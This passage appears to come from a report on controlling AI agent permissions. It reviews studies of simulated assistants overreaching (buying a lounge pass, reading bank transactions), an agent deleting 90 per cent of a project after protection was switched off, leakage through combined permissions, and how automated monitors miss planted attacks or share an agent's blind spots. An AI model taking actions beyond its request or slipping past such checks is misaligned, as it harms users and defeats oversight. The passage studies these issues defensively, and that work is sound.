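Users could set the limits themselves. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions.

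One group approved every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model refers doubtful actions | Own rules |
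|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between people with their own rules and the second group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

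Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. "Never" rules stopped all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but also blocked 11 actions that the task required. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private data, even though no task needed any.

In the second group, the model referred every overreaching action to a person, and people approved 46 per cent of them. An automated check that asks a person about a harmful action can therefore protect much less than one that blocks it.

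Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Even excluding those calls, people who wrote rules approved 61 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32 per cent in the group that reviewed every action. The experiment doesn't show why, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already taken care of safety.

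Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so not everyone was assigned to a group at random. Among those who were, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. No real money or data was at risk, and the four categories were broad. A head of security who writes rules for known servers also has more information than someone guessing what an assistant might do. The result is stronger evidence against leaving most decisions to "ask" than against rules in general.

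### Automated checks in place of routine approval

An automated check makes most decisions about what an agent may do without asking. In Claude Code, a language model screens the agent's actions and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. The agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

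Fixed rules still apply alongside the model. The user's own permission rules come first, but the check ignores any that would allow almost every command. The model is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Users who want to take such an action have to run it themselves or leave this mode.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, this check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The company also compared the two in real use, taking sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session by how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3 per cent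 of those with manual approval.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session. If, for example, each method covered 10,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 400 automated ones, the published rates would mean about six harmful manual sessions and ten harmful automated ones, reversing the automated method's apparent advantage. Anthropic does not say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged.

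Users also chose their own method, because the automated check was not yet the default. Those who chose the check may have had more experience or safer tasks. The comparison could also be biased against the check, because it lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. The results are consistent with the check being safer than people's usual habit of clicking through requests, but they cannot show that the check caused the difference.

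Other tests give some idea of what the check misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the figures do not apply directly to normal use. Yan cites another stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

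A check may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both come from the same developer. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability. Let b be the chance that the agent makes a harmful error in a given situation, and t the chance that the check misses it. The average rate of errors that get through is

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is an average over situations. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the check tends to miss errors in the same situations in which the agent tends to make them. If the agent errs in 1 per cent of cases and the check misses 10 per cent of errors regardless of the situation, one case in 1,000 gets through. If it misses 30 per cent of this agent's own errors, three do.

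A company could measure this by comparing how often the check misses the agent's real errors with how often it misses errors from other sources. Anthropic's published miss rates come from planted commands and synthetic attacks, so they do not settle the question. A fixed rule that nobody may delete backups has no such blind spot, which is a reason to keep hard limits alongside automated checks.

Anthropic says the check does not eliminate risk and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The testers' poor results do not undermine that advice, because an analyst who receives only two serious requests a night can investigate both.

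### Unforeseen cases and harmless steps that combine

Nobody can list everything an agent might do. An owner can partly solve this by forbidding any action that isn't on a list of permitted ones, but a defence agent would then be unable to respond to a new kind of attack. If the agent instead asks a person to approve unlisted actions, it can still respond, but with a delay, and the person has more requests to review.

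Even a clear rule may not cover everything its author intended. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions, so that a rule such as "never delete" could apply to all of them. In a simulation, the rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. The test set was deliberately difficult, but Yan concludes that the program is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself.

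Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may read payroll records and send messages to suppliers can leak the payroll. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 50 permissions form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. It is easier to limit the result. A hospital with three login servers could require at least two to stay online, so an agent could isolate one but not a second, even if isolating the second seemed sensible. The hospital could also stop an agent from sending anything outside once it had opened confidential files.

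Such rules work only if they apply to the combined actions of all agents. Otherwise, two agents that are each allowed to isolate one login server could together leave the hospital with only one. The rules also protect only the results that someone specified, so the hospital still needs backups and a way to halt the agents.

### When people switch the limits off

If limits are too tight, users can respond by removing them, which leaves the agent with more freedom than looser limits would have. Zhong and colleagues found that rigid rules, either too loose or too strict, contributed to 130 of the 290 reports. In one, a user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands,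 which can run any program on the computer.

A company can take the switch away from users, and Ghanem would make any widening of the limits a formal decision recorded under the name of the person who made it. This protects against a hasty choice at 3 a.m. But if the decision takes a week, analysts may get around the limit, for example by giving the agent their own passwords, which would also make the record of who did what inaccurate.

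A SOC could offer temporary exceptions that cover one action on named machines and expire automatically, so analysts do not have to switch off a whole protection to finish one task. It could also count how often each limit blocks legitimate work. If analysts request the same exception every night, they probably need a permanent, narrow permission for that task.
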